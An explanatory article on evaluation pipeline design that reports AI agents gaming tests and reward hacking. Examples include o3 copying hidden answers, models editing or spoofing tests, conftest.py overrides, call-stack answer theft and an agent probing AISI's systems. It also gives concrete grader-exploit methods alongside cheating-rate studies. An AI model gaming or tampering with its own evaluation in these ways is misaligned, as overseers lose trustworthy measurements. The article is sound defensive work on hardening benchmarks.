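# Separating the solver, the scorer and the reference answer in language model evaluation

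## What are the solver, the scorer and the reference?

In an evaluation of a language model, a computer program gives the model a series of tasks, grades its work on each one and reports a summary figure, often the percentage of correct answers. Researchers use this figure to track progress and companies use it to decide which model to deploy, as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues note in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026).

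Every evaluation of this kind has a solver, a scorer and a reference. The solver is the model or agent being tested, together with its prompts and tools. (An agent is a model that works over many steps, running commands or editing files, whereas a plain model replies once.) The solver produces a submission, which may be an answer, a file or a change to some code. The scorer, which can be a short program, another language model or a person, scores the submission by comparing it with the reference. The reference can be a stored correct answer, a worked solution or the expected output of a test.

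The solver, the scorer and the reference are like the student, the marker and the answer key in a school exam. The comparison no longer holds when the solver is an agent, because an agent may work on the same computer that stores the reference and runs the scorer.

### One question through the pipeline

For the question "What is 17% of 240?", the reference is 40.8. The pipeline sends the solver only the question. The solver might reply, "To find 17% of 240, multiply 240 by 0.17. That gives 40.8." A human marker would immediately mark this correct, but a program that compares the whole reply with "40.8" would mark it wrong because the texts differ. The scorer therefore has to extract the answer from the reply before comparing it with the reference.

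The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers*, a page of documentation for the institute's evaluation framework Inspect, contains a scorer that does both jobs in a few lines of code. It lists every number in the reply, here 17, 240, 240, 0.17 and 40.8, and keeps the last one. It then marks the answer *a* correct if it lies close enough to the reference *r*, with a default tolerance of 1%:

|*a* − *r*| ≤ 0.01 × |*r*|

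For a reference of 40.8, the margin is 0.408, so the reply passes. A rounded 41 would also pass, but 40 would fail. Whoever designs the evaluation should decide whether 41 counts as correct, preferably before the run. The scorer can also extract the wrong number. If the reply had ended "so 40.8 is 17% of 240", the scorer would have extracted 240 and marked a correct answer wrong.

The item now has a score of 1 or 0, and the pipeline averages over all the items:

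accuracy = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The denominator *n*, and therefore the average, depends on a judgement about whether the solver's or the scorer's output failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items. The solver gets one right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and a grading model returns a verdict on the fourth that the program cannot read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it includes only the two items with a verdict in the denominator. Counting the other two as failures would give 1/4. But when the solver ignores the requested answer format, Inspect keeps the item in the denominator and counts it as wrong.

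Other frameworks follow much the same sequence. The steps in lm-evaluation-harness' *lm_eval.scorers* are filter, score, reduce and aggregate, according to its documentation. "Filter" is the extraction step, and "reduce" combines several attempts at one question into a single value before averaging.

### The same parts in Inspect

The documentation for *Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, defines an evaluation as a "Task" that joins a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table with an `input` column for the question and a `target` column for the reference, so the arithmetic item would occupy one row. The reference is therefore part of the dataset rather than a separate component. A solver can be as simple as a single call to the model or as elaborate as a full agent with tools. The scorer takes the final state of the run and the target, and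 returns a score.

This arrangement makes evaluations easy to reuse. The person running an evaluation can switch to another model or solver from the command line without changing the questions or the grading. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks*, changing the dataset, the scorer or the metrics requires altering the task in code. This suits comparisons between models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, but allows prompts to vary when the goal is to find out the best a model can do.

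Dividing the code this way determines who writes which function, but it does not by itself stop an agent from reaching the other parts. Inspect's tutorial has a solver that looks up a hint stored with the question and passes it to the model on request. A carelessly written solver could pass on a stored solution just as easily.

A sandbox, an isolated container in which an agent can run commands, does not always keep the scorer separate from the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* explains that the code of tools, agents and scorers runs in the main evaluation process, and that only the work they send through the sandbox interface runs in the container. But when the scorer needs to run the agent's code, Houlamy and colleagues point out, it typically does so in the sandbox where the agent has been working, alongside any files, tools and processes the agent left behind. Even trustworthy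 scoring code may therefore take its measurements in an environment that the agent was able to change.

The solver and scorer can also be separate in name only when an evaluation doesn't involve running code. If the scorer is a language model and the operator doesn't specify a different one, Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers.

### Exact matches, tests and judges

Exact-match scoring compares the submission, or an answer extracted from it, with the reference by a fixed rule. The arithmetic scorer works similarly but allows a tolerance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* lists several versions, from one that requires the whole output to equal the target to one that looks for the target anywhere in the text. A mathematical version can recognise 2x+3 and 3+2x as the same expression. These scorers take little compute and give the same verdict every time, but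 they apply their rules literally. The version that looks for the target anywhere would accept "140.8" for 40.8, because "140.8" contains "40.8". Inspect's numeric comparison rejects "60%" when the target is 60 because, as the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* explains, 60% could mean either 60 or 0.6. A reference author who wants to accept both has to store both. The reference and the scoring rule therefore have to be compatible, even when different people write them.

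Test-based scoring suits programming tasks, where many different programs may be right. The scorer runs the submission and checks what it does. In one task that Houlamy and colleagues describe, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" returns "ace". The test runs the new code and compares the result with the stored value "ace", which is the reference. Harbor, a framework for tasks of this kind, keeps the instruction, the environment, the tests and an optional reference solution in separate folders or files. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* shows how these parts map onto Inspect. The instruction becomes the input, the test script becomes the scorer, and the reference solution becomes a substitute solver, which the evaluator can run in the agent's place as a sanity check. If the reference solution fails the tests, something is wrong with the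 task.

A judge is a language model used as a scorer, for open-ended answers that no fixed rule can match. Inspect's standard judge receives a prompt containing the question, the submission, a criterion and grading instructions. It can reason in writing before it ends with a letter for correct or incorrect, which a text search then extracts. The criterion comes from the `target` column, so the reference may be a sentence of guidance, such as the UK AI Security Institute's example, "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." For longer work, the guidance becomes a rubric, which lists what a submission must contain and which faults fail it. Some tasks add source material, the documents or instructions that the submission had to respect. If the task is to summarise a report, the report is source material, and a stored summary of it is a reference.

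A judge lets an evaluation measure more, but it adds another model that can make mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check the grader for bias and to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they tend to drift towards abilities that a machine can score easily. Evaluators can also combine scoring methods. A Harbor test script may call a judge, and Inspect can try an exact match first and call a judge only if that fails. This saves money, but it is reliable only if the first scorer never passes a wrong answer, and the "140.8" case shows that this is not a safe assumption for every rule.

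### Why an agent needs more protection

A model that only returns text has one way to affect its score, which is the text. It cannot open the file that holds the answers. Provided the scorer treats the reply as data, the reply cannot do anything on the scoring machine either. Inspect's mathematical scorer takes care on this point and never runs an answer as Python code. (A judge reads the reply as language, so wording can still sway it.)

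An agent can act at two times. During the task, it works in a task environment, an isolated computer or container where it can read files, replace programs and start background processes. Then, for most coding tasks, the scorer has to run the agent's code to grade it, which gives the code another chance to act. Houlamy and colleagues regard execution as the difficult part of grading for this reason. While it runs, the code can report false results, modify the tests around it or interfere with the process that collects its outputs.

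Moving the submission to a test environment, which is a fresh container used only for grading, removes old background processes, but the submitted code still runs there. Houlamy and colleagues therefore propose split verification, in which one environment runs the submission and a separate trusted process compares the outputs with the hidden data, meaning everything used in grading that the solver must not see. Limited accounts inside the container are a weak substitute, and the UK AI Security Institute advises evaluators not to rely on them against an adversarial model, since a capable one may gain full administrator rights in the container.

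Some agent tasks can be scored without running the agent's code. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent searches a sandboxed machine for a secret string, the flag, and submits it. The scorer only has to check whether the answer contains the flag. The reference is deliberately placed in the task environment, because the task is to find it. The evaluator still has to block easier ways to get the flag, such as a published list of flags.

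Programming contests faced this problem well before language model evaluation did. Their graders compile and run contestants' programs on secret test data, and *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (Forišek, 2006) proposed designing these graders as secure IT systems. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) reports that contestants' programs could surprisingly often read files containing the secret inputs, and even the correct outputs, usually because someone had misconfigured the system. For tasks in which a program reads an input and produces an output, Mareš recommends doing all checking outside the sandbox after the program has stopped. This advice only partly applies to coding agents because, as Houlamy and colleagues observe, an agent submits a modified environment rather than a single program as a contestant does.

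### Who may read or change what

Limits on access serve two aims. The first is to make the score reflect the solver's own work. Any part of the score that the solver earns through a shortcut, instead of the ability being measured, is score inflation. The second is to keep irrelevant information from affecting the verdict, so that two equally good submissions receive the same score whichever model wrote them.

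The table shows how these aims apply to an ordinary evaluation with a private reference. The transcript is the record of the solver's messages, its tool calls and their results.

| | Question | Reference | Scoring rules | Transcript | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Reads | No access | May read if public; never changes | Adds to it by acting; cannot edit it | No access during the run |
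| Scorer | Reads | Reads | Applies | Reads only what the rules call for | Writes |
| Reference author | Writes | Writes | Writes | Reads trial runs | Reads |
| Operator | Reads; chooses which items to run | Reads; changes only in a new version of the task | Reads; may choose the judge, the same one for every model | Reads; never edits | Reads; may exclude or zero an item, giving a reason |

An evaluator could choose differently for several of these entries. The solver may read the scoring rules because a sound design should still work when the rules are public. Houlamy and colleagues, for example, keep only the hidden data and a random seed secret. The scorer sees only part of the transcript, as in Inspect's default, which shows a judge the original question and the final answer but not the conversation in between. Reference authors read trial runs because early outputs often expose gaps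 in a rubric. The international network accepts revisions to the rubric if the evaluator documents what changed, why, and how it affected the results.

The rule that evaluators relax most often is the one against showing the solver its score during a run. Inspect's capture-the-flag example allows three attempts, so an agent that tries again knows that its previous answer was wrong. Mareš treats all such feedback as a covert channel, a small leak of information across a security barrier. The leak barely helps an agent find a long random flag, but a single retry gives away the answer to a yes-or-no question.

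The operator has the widest powers, including changing a score after the run. Inspect has separate labels for items the operator excludes and items the operator sets to zero, and the choice affects the result. If a solver gets eight out of ten items right and the operator finds that it copied one of the eight, excluding that item gives 7/9, or 78%, and zeroing it gives 7/10, or 70%.

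## What happens when the solver can reach the answers or the scorer?

An agent with unintended access can inflate its score in two ways. It can read hidden data, such as a stored answer, and submit what it finds. The scorer then correctly marks the submission as right, but the score no longer shows whether the agent could have solved the task. The agent can also change the grading, for example by altering a test or making a failed test report a pass, and then the score may have nothing to do with the submission. Taking the answers off the agent's computer prevents the agent from reading them, but a scorer that runs on that computer is still open to tampering.

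In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), OpenAI's o3 had to search a large service log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. It found a file of precomputed answers that the task description didn't mention, and copied them in two steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, also saw o3 interfere with grading. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a case in which o3 tampered with the clock that the scoring program relied on.

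Researchers call both behaviours reward hacking, a term that also covers shortcuts that need no special access. In another of Thaman's tasks, the solver had to train a small model and report its performance. The checker only confirmed that the report had the right fields, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero filled them with invented figures. Moving the checker to a separate computer would not have made it stricter. Thaman detected the invented figures by recalculating the results on hidden data.

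### What a solver could exploit

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) test how vulnerable popular benchmarks are using BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then looks for eight classes of flaw, and finally writes an exploit and runs it to check that it works. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during an evaluation.

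Wang and colleagues audited ten agent benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, web browsing and desktop use. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. On eight of the benchmarks, the main flaws let the agent influence its own grading. Either the agent and the scorer shared an environment, or the scorer ran input that the agent controlled or relied on output that the agent could alter. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, restores its official test files before grading but then relies on results from a container that the submission can modify. On the other two benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-Bench, the agent could reach the answers and the scoring rules were weak.

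Repairing the benchmarks often failed to prevent further exploits. A second coding agent's patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Three rounds of attack and repair on those four benchmarks reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, although BenchJack's failure to find more exploits doesn't guarantee that none remain. Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs a redesign when its agent and scorer are not separated enough.

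BenchJack's success rates measure how vulnerable benchmarks are to cheating, and are little evidence of how solvers usually behave. BenchJack studied each benchmark's code beforehand in order to cheat, whereas an ordinary solver has a task to complete. A benchmark that BenchJack can exploit completely could still produce genuine scores if no solver tried to exploit it.

### What solvers did without being told to cheat

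METR reported in June 2025 that frontier models were reward hacking in its evaluations, apparently aware that their users would not want this. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's rates as 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research engineering tasks. Because the rates differ so much between sets of tasks, a cheating rate means little without a description of the tasks.

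Thaman designed the Reward Hacking Benchmark to measure how often models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The 13 models worked on jobs such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up code. Thaman instructed them to complete the task and did not mention cheating or monitoring. The standard environment imitated common practice by leaving grading scripts and files with useful hints in the agent's workspace. A program checked each run's log for exploits, separately from whether the answer was correct. Thaman reviewed 100 of these verdicts by hand and disagreed with three, all borderline cases that the program had flagged.

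Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took them in 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, took them in only 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, and Thaman suspects that this accounts for much of the difference. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

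Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, reaching 22.3% for R1-Zero and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Sonnet alone is too small to be statistically significant, but the rise across all the models suggests that a model that doesn't exploit shortcuts on easy tasks may still do so on hard ones.

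The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity evaluations, where the rules define which actions are in scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it monitored tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not consistently try more or less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat at a rate of 14.1%. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of the attempts inflated its published results. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

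Solvers may also try to learn how the scorer works. OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked rather than in stealing answers.

Current models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5,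 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The test behind these figures has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It covers more than attacks on scoring. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. That would be serious in a workplace, but it would not necessarily inflate a benchmark score. Gray Swan's rates are therefore a rough guide to which models need the closest watching, but an evaluator cannot use them to work out how much to subtract from a score.

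### Dreadnode's study of 22 models

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured the effect on scores directly in *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026). They ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. The challenges came from past competitions, and solutions to some of them were online. Each agent had a command line, Python, file access and web search in its own sandbox, and attacked a server in a separate sandbox. A program outside the agent's sandbox checked the flag, so the study is mostly about reading answers rather than changing grades.

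Every model attempted every challenge once under each of three sets of instructions:

- The baseline said nothing about cheating and left the models free to search the web.
- The standard version told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching the internet for a solution or looking for the flag in the evaluation's own files.
- The severe version listed the forbidden actions, said that the run was monitored and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

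This produced 1,518 transcripts, and the researchers audited all of them. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each one, and a pattern-matching program then searched for signs of cheating that the judge had missed. Most of these misses were in transcripts of more than 100 messages. When the judge and the program disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person settled any disagreements that remained. Searching for a solution to the specific challenge counted as cheating, as did looking for the flag or evaluation files in the agent's own sandbox, but researching a general technique did not. The researchers counted failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones.

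They excluded the 23 runs of Grok 4.20 under the standard instructions, because the model mostly stopped without doing anything. The remaining 1,495 runs gave these results:

| Instructions | Runs | Runs with cheating | All passes | Passes without cheating | Passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 506 | 33.0% | 210 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) | 78 |
| Standard | 483 | 18.6% | 204 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) | 30 |
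| Severe | 506 | 8.5% | 185 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) | 11 |

Under the baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and cheating accounted for 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%). Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in at most 3.4% of the transcripts they examined, partly because they used narrower definitions.

Two facts qualify the 37.1%. Web searches featured in 161 of the 167 baseline runs with cheating, and the baseline instructions allowed web search, so a model that looked up a solution defeated the purpose of the test without breaking its instructions. A search for the solution also counted as cheating even if it found nothing useful, so cheating may have contributed little to some of the 78 passes.

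The size of the inflation is less certain than the table makes it look. GPT-5.4 passed 10 challenges under the baseline, only 2 of them without cheating, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. Under the standard instructions, however, it solved 9 without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20. The researchers estimate that chance alone can make two runs of the same model differ by about four challenges, and both increases are well above that. These models could evidently solve many challenges whose solutions they had previously looked up. The baseline pass rate therefore includes challenges they didn't solve unaided, but removing those passes leaves a rate lower than they could have achieved without cheating. An evaluator who finds cheating in the transcripts can discard the affected passes, but has to rerun those tasks with the shortcut blocked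 to measure the model's real ability.

Even under the severe instructions, eight models cheated on challenges that they passed. In seven runs, a model referred to the rule against cheating and then broke it. The number of runs with web searches for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but the number with searches of the sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the sandbox only under the severe instructions, not under the baseline. The researchers suggest that the instructions may have redirected some of the cheating. The rise could be chance, since there were so few cases and only one run per challenge, but the severe instructions explicitly forbade this behaviour and did not reduce it.

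In *Every Model Cheats*, a shorter version of the paper for the company's website, Kouremetis (2026) says that the instructions backfired on four models. The full paper does not support this, because the increases it reports for individual models are no larger than chance could produce.

### Why instructions do not replace access limits

Instructions are worth including because they are easy to add and clearly help, but their effect varies too much for an evaluator to rely on them. *ImpossibleBench* shows this well, because its design removes most of the doubt about whether a solver cheated. Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In some tasks they altered one expected value, so that a test might require 5 from a function that should return 4. In others they kept the original test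 and added one that contradicted it. They told the solvers to follow the specification. A solver can pass only by violating it, so an honest solver should fail every task.

The solvers could read and edit the tests, although they were told not to change them, and they had up to ten attempts. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the simpler LiveCodeBench problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result.

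Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on LiveCodeBench than on SWE-bench. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, a strict prompt that told the model to stop and report a faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. On the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only took GPT-5 from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50%. The loosest prompt also asked for all tests to pass, so a solver that made them pass was arguably following one of two conflicting instructions. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

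Instructing a model not to look up the answer also makes its score depend on obedience. If two models are equally skilled but only one obeys, the other will score higher. This difference in obedience no longer matters if neither model can reach the answer. The evaluator also can't know in advance whether a prompt will work on a new model, and has to audit the transcripts to find out.

Zhong and colleagues also tested access limits. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, where running the tests helps an honest programmer. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented solvers from editing them. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not stop a solver from tailoring its code to the tests it could see. Letting solvers stop and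 ask for human help also worked well for some models. It lowered GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

In Thaman's benchmark, hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The changes included restricting file access, protecting the grading files, checking output more strictly and verifying each step. Thaman expects such measures to need regular updating as models find subtler exploits.

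AISI had to rely on access limits when a set-up mistake made one of its cybersecurity tasks impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

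## How can a pipeline keep the solver away from both?

Pipelines for coding tasks differ widely in how far they separate an agent from the answers and the scorer. The table lists six designs, from least to most separation, each with a benchmark or framework that uses it. Houlamy and colleagues compared these systems with SplitBench, a framework they published in November 2026.

| Design | Example | What the scorer still has to trust |
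|---|---|---|
| Tests run in the task environment | SWE-Lancer | Every file, tool and process the agent left behind |
| Scoring code runs there under another user account | METR Task Standard | The barrier between the accounts, and any shared software the agent could change |
| A fresh container receives the submission | SWE-bench harness | A test log that the submitted code can write to |
| A separate verifier container has its own software | Harbor, separate mode | The submitted code, if the tests run it |
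| An unprivileged worker runs inside the verifier container | Rewardkit Worker | File permissions, the operating system's kernel and the task author's choices |
| Split verification | SplitBench | The isolation between containers, the task's own tests and SplitBench's own code |

The scripting-language task mentioned earlier shows what each design has to prevent. It comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs in software repositories. The agent submits a modified version of the interpreter for a language called ABS. The interpreter is the Go program that runs ABS code, and it must return "ace" for the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`. In the original benchmark, one Go test file contains the expression, the expected value "ace" and the code that compares the result with it.

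### Grading on the agent's computer

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, grades the work on the machine the agent used, as does Harbor's shared mode. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, the verifier (Harbor's term for the scorer) can access the agent's working directory and any tools the agent installed. Harbor's *Overview* explains that the test script then writes the score to a file in that container. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration*, part of the NeMo Evaluator documentation, also describes running verification in the sandbox that the agent modified. The sample code for SWE-bench awards a full score whenever the test command returns exit code 0, the standard signal for success.

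This design is simple, and it lets the scorer check things a copied file can't show, such as whether a server is running. But the scorer has to rely on everything the agent could have changed. In one attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent replaced a download program. The test setup later used that program to install its test runner and got a modified one that always reported success. An agent working on ABS could similarly replace the `go` command with a script that prints the output of a passing test. Copying the test file into the container after the agent has finished would hide "ace" during the task, but the scorer would still run the replaced command.

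The METR Task Standard, a format for agent tasks, also runs the scoring code in the agent's container, but under a different Unix user account. Harbor lets task authors assign separate accounts too. File permissions can then stop the agent from opening a file that contains "ace" or replacing the system's copy of `go`. This protection depends on the agent not gaining administrator rights, and the UK AI Security Institute warns against assuming that capable models won't gain them.

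An agent can also exploit a scorer that has more access rights than it does. Suppose the agent has to write its answer to a file, but instead creates a link with that name pointing to the reference answer. A scorer that opens the file with administrator rights follows the link, finds the correct answer and awards a pass. In Inspect, the scorer can avoid this by reading the file with the agent's permissions, which also apply when it follows a link. The UK AI Security Institute explains that the evaluation's author has to request this by naming the agent's account. If the author names no account and the container's default is the administrator, the scorer reads the file with full access.

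### Moving the submission to another container

The SWE-bench harness starts a fresh container, applies the agent's patch (a file listing its changes to the code) and runs the tests there. Background processes and a replaced `go` command would stay behind in the old container. But the harness still reads the verdict from the test log, which the patched code can write to. According to a comment in the harness's own code, a patch can print lines that look like passing tests. Houlamy and colleagues report that the harness catches these lines only if the test command also exits with an error.

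A patch can change the results without printing anything itself. Many Python projects use the test runner pytest, which automatically loads any file called `conftest.py`. A patch can add such a file with a function that overwrites the outcome of each test. Pytest then runs the official tests unaltered but reports that they all passed.

Harbor's separate mode gives the verifier its own container, built from an image that already contains the tests. The only files that cross from the agent's container are those the task author lists and those the agent puts in a designated output folder. When Harbor (2026) announced the mode in May, the benefits it listed included an extra security boundary and the option of installing the grading software in advance. The main restriction is that the verifier can't inspect running processes, so anything it needs has to be in a file.

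This design is strong when the submission is data. If the agent's answer is a JSON file containing a few numbers, the verifier can parse the file and compare the numbers with the reference, so none of the agent's code runs where it could read the reference.

Some tasks leave their evidence in a supporting container, for example in a database that the agent had to fill. Harbor can collect files from these containers, and stops the agent's container first so that leftover processes can't interfere. The evidence is reliable only if the agent never ran its own code in the supporting container, and preventing that is the task author's job. In tasks with several steps, Harbor can't stop the agent's container until the last step, because later steps need it. Harbor therefore advises authors to wait until then to collect any evidence that an agent might want to tamper with.

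Harbor's documentation is inconsistent about the default mode. *Core Concepts* lists it as shared, but *Environment variables* lists it as separate, so an author should set the mode explicitly. An author should also set network access explicitly, because a separate verifier without its own network settings copies those of the agent's container, which allow full internet access by default.

### Why a separate container is not enough

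DeepSWE uses Harbor's separate mode, but its submissions are code. The verifier applies the agent's patch and then runs the tests, so the modified ABS interpreter and the test file containing "ace" are in the same container. The submitted code can exploit this in two ways.

The Go test calls the interpreter directly, so the agent's code runs inside the test program and can report its own result by printing a pass before any comparison takes place. Houlamy and colleagues also tried an even simpler attack, in which the submission added a test file that printed a pass for every expected test, and the original grader accepted it.

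The code can also look for the answer. The expected value is on the container's disk and, once the test starts, also in the memory of the program running the agent's code. In a similar case in Python, METR saw a model search the call stack, the record of which functions are currently running, and retrieve an answer the scorer had already calculated. If an ABS submission found "ace" this way and returned it, the scorer would mark it correct even if the code had not tampered with the comparison.

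Repeatedly hardening the verifier does not seem to solve the problem. In a 2026 study cited by Houlamy and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier to a clean container and improved its defences over several rounds. The strongest attacker, which could read the verifier's code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on their Terminal-Bench tasks.

A stronger sandbox wouldn't help much either. The `conftest.py` file and the call-stack search work entirely inside the container and use only the access that the benchmark gives them, so a virtual machine, which is harder to break out of, wouldn't stop these attacks. The evaluator has to change what the submitted code can reach and what the scorer accepts as evidence.

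### An unprivileged worker

Rewardkit is Harbor's package for writing graders. In *Motivation & Design*, the Harbor team reports that popular benchmarks often relied on complicated scripts and that copying code between tasks led to subtle grading errors. In its basic form, Rewardkit runs its checks on the agent's workspace, and Harbor reads the score from a file that the checks write in the container.

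In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's verifiers, Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker. It lets a grader run the submitted code inside the verifier container under an account with few rights. The grader then compares the outputs under its own account. For the ABS task, the worker would run the interpreter on `"abcdef"[::2]` and return the result, while file permissions would keep the interpreter from opening the file that contains the expected answer, "ace". Terminal-Bench began to adopt the Worker in November.

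This deals with the most direct form of self-reporting, but the answers are still in the same container as the submitted code. If that code gained administrator rights through a flaw in the kernel or a mistake in the container image, it could read the answers. The protection also depends on how each task author uses the Worker. If a grader treats exit code 0 as proof of success, a submission could still pass by exiting early with that code.

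Houlamy and colleagues, whose own framework is an alternative to the Worker, point out two further differences. All of a task's test cases share one container, so one case can affect the next. The Worker itself limits only running time and output size, leaving processor use, memory and network access to the container's settings. An author could tighten those settings, but SplitBench enforces such limits for every task.

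### What SplitBench assumes

SplitBench implements split verification, so the expected answers never enter a container that runs the agent's code. Its trusted process, the Oracle, holds the hidden data and determines the verdict.

Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent may know the entire grading procedure except the hidden data and the random seed, and that the submitted code can take complete control of the test environment and return any output. SplitBench still relies on containers enforcing their boundaries, on the benchmark's instructions and tests being sound, and on its own components working correctly.

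The last of these assumptions is limited. SplitBench does not try to prevent escapes through bugs in the container software itself, but an escape through a badly chosen container setting would count as a successful attack on the framework, as would a malformed file that crashed its parser.

The framework has four security goals:

- Mutual isolation: the agent and the scorer run in separate environments, and the submission travels between them through one defined channel.
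- Verdict integrity: only the scorer decides whether an attempt passes, even if the submitted code controls the test environment.
- Test case isolation: nothing that happens in one test case can affect another.
- Access control: the agent can reach only the resources that the task's policy allows.

SplitBench sorts each task's files into three visibility classes. Public materials, such as the ABS instructions, are available to the agent while it works. Evaluation inputs are the helper programs that build and run the submission, and they appear only in the test environment. Hidden materials, including "ace" and any test inputs that SplitBench has not yet released, stay on the trusted side.

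### From the agent's files to a test

When the agent finishes the ABS task, SplitBench stops the task environment and compares the agent's files with the baseline, which is the environment's original image. It compares only the directories that should hold the agent's work, which for ABS means the interpreter's repository without the Go test files and the cache of compiled code. SplitBench lists each changed file with a digest (a short code computed from the file's contents) and limits the number and total size of the files.

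These changed files are the submission. A replaced `go` command would not be included because it lies outside the repository, and neither would a running process or an edited test file. Because the program that collects the files has to read material the agent controls, SplitBench runs it in a container without network access, never executes anything from the workspace, and checks the program's output against the rules again.

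SplitBench then copies the submission onto a fresh baseline, builds the modified interpreter once, and saves the result as a snapshot. Every test case starts from its own copy of the snapshot. A case is a single test or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. The ABS task has 12 tests with 109 inputs, which the converted version runs as four cases. SplitBench deletes each case's environment as soon as the case ends.

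The Terminal-Bench task polyglot-c-py shows why a fresh environment for each case matters. The agent has to write one file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same container, so the Python version can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench runs the two versions in different environments, so the replacement has no effect.

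### The `plan` and `judge` functions

A SplitBench task author writes the Oracle as two functions. The first, `plan`, reads the hidden data and prepares the test cases. For ABS, each entry in the hidden data contains an expression and its expected value. `plan` puts the expression, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, in the package for the test environment and keeps the expected value, "ace", in a separate record for the Oracle.

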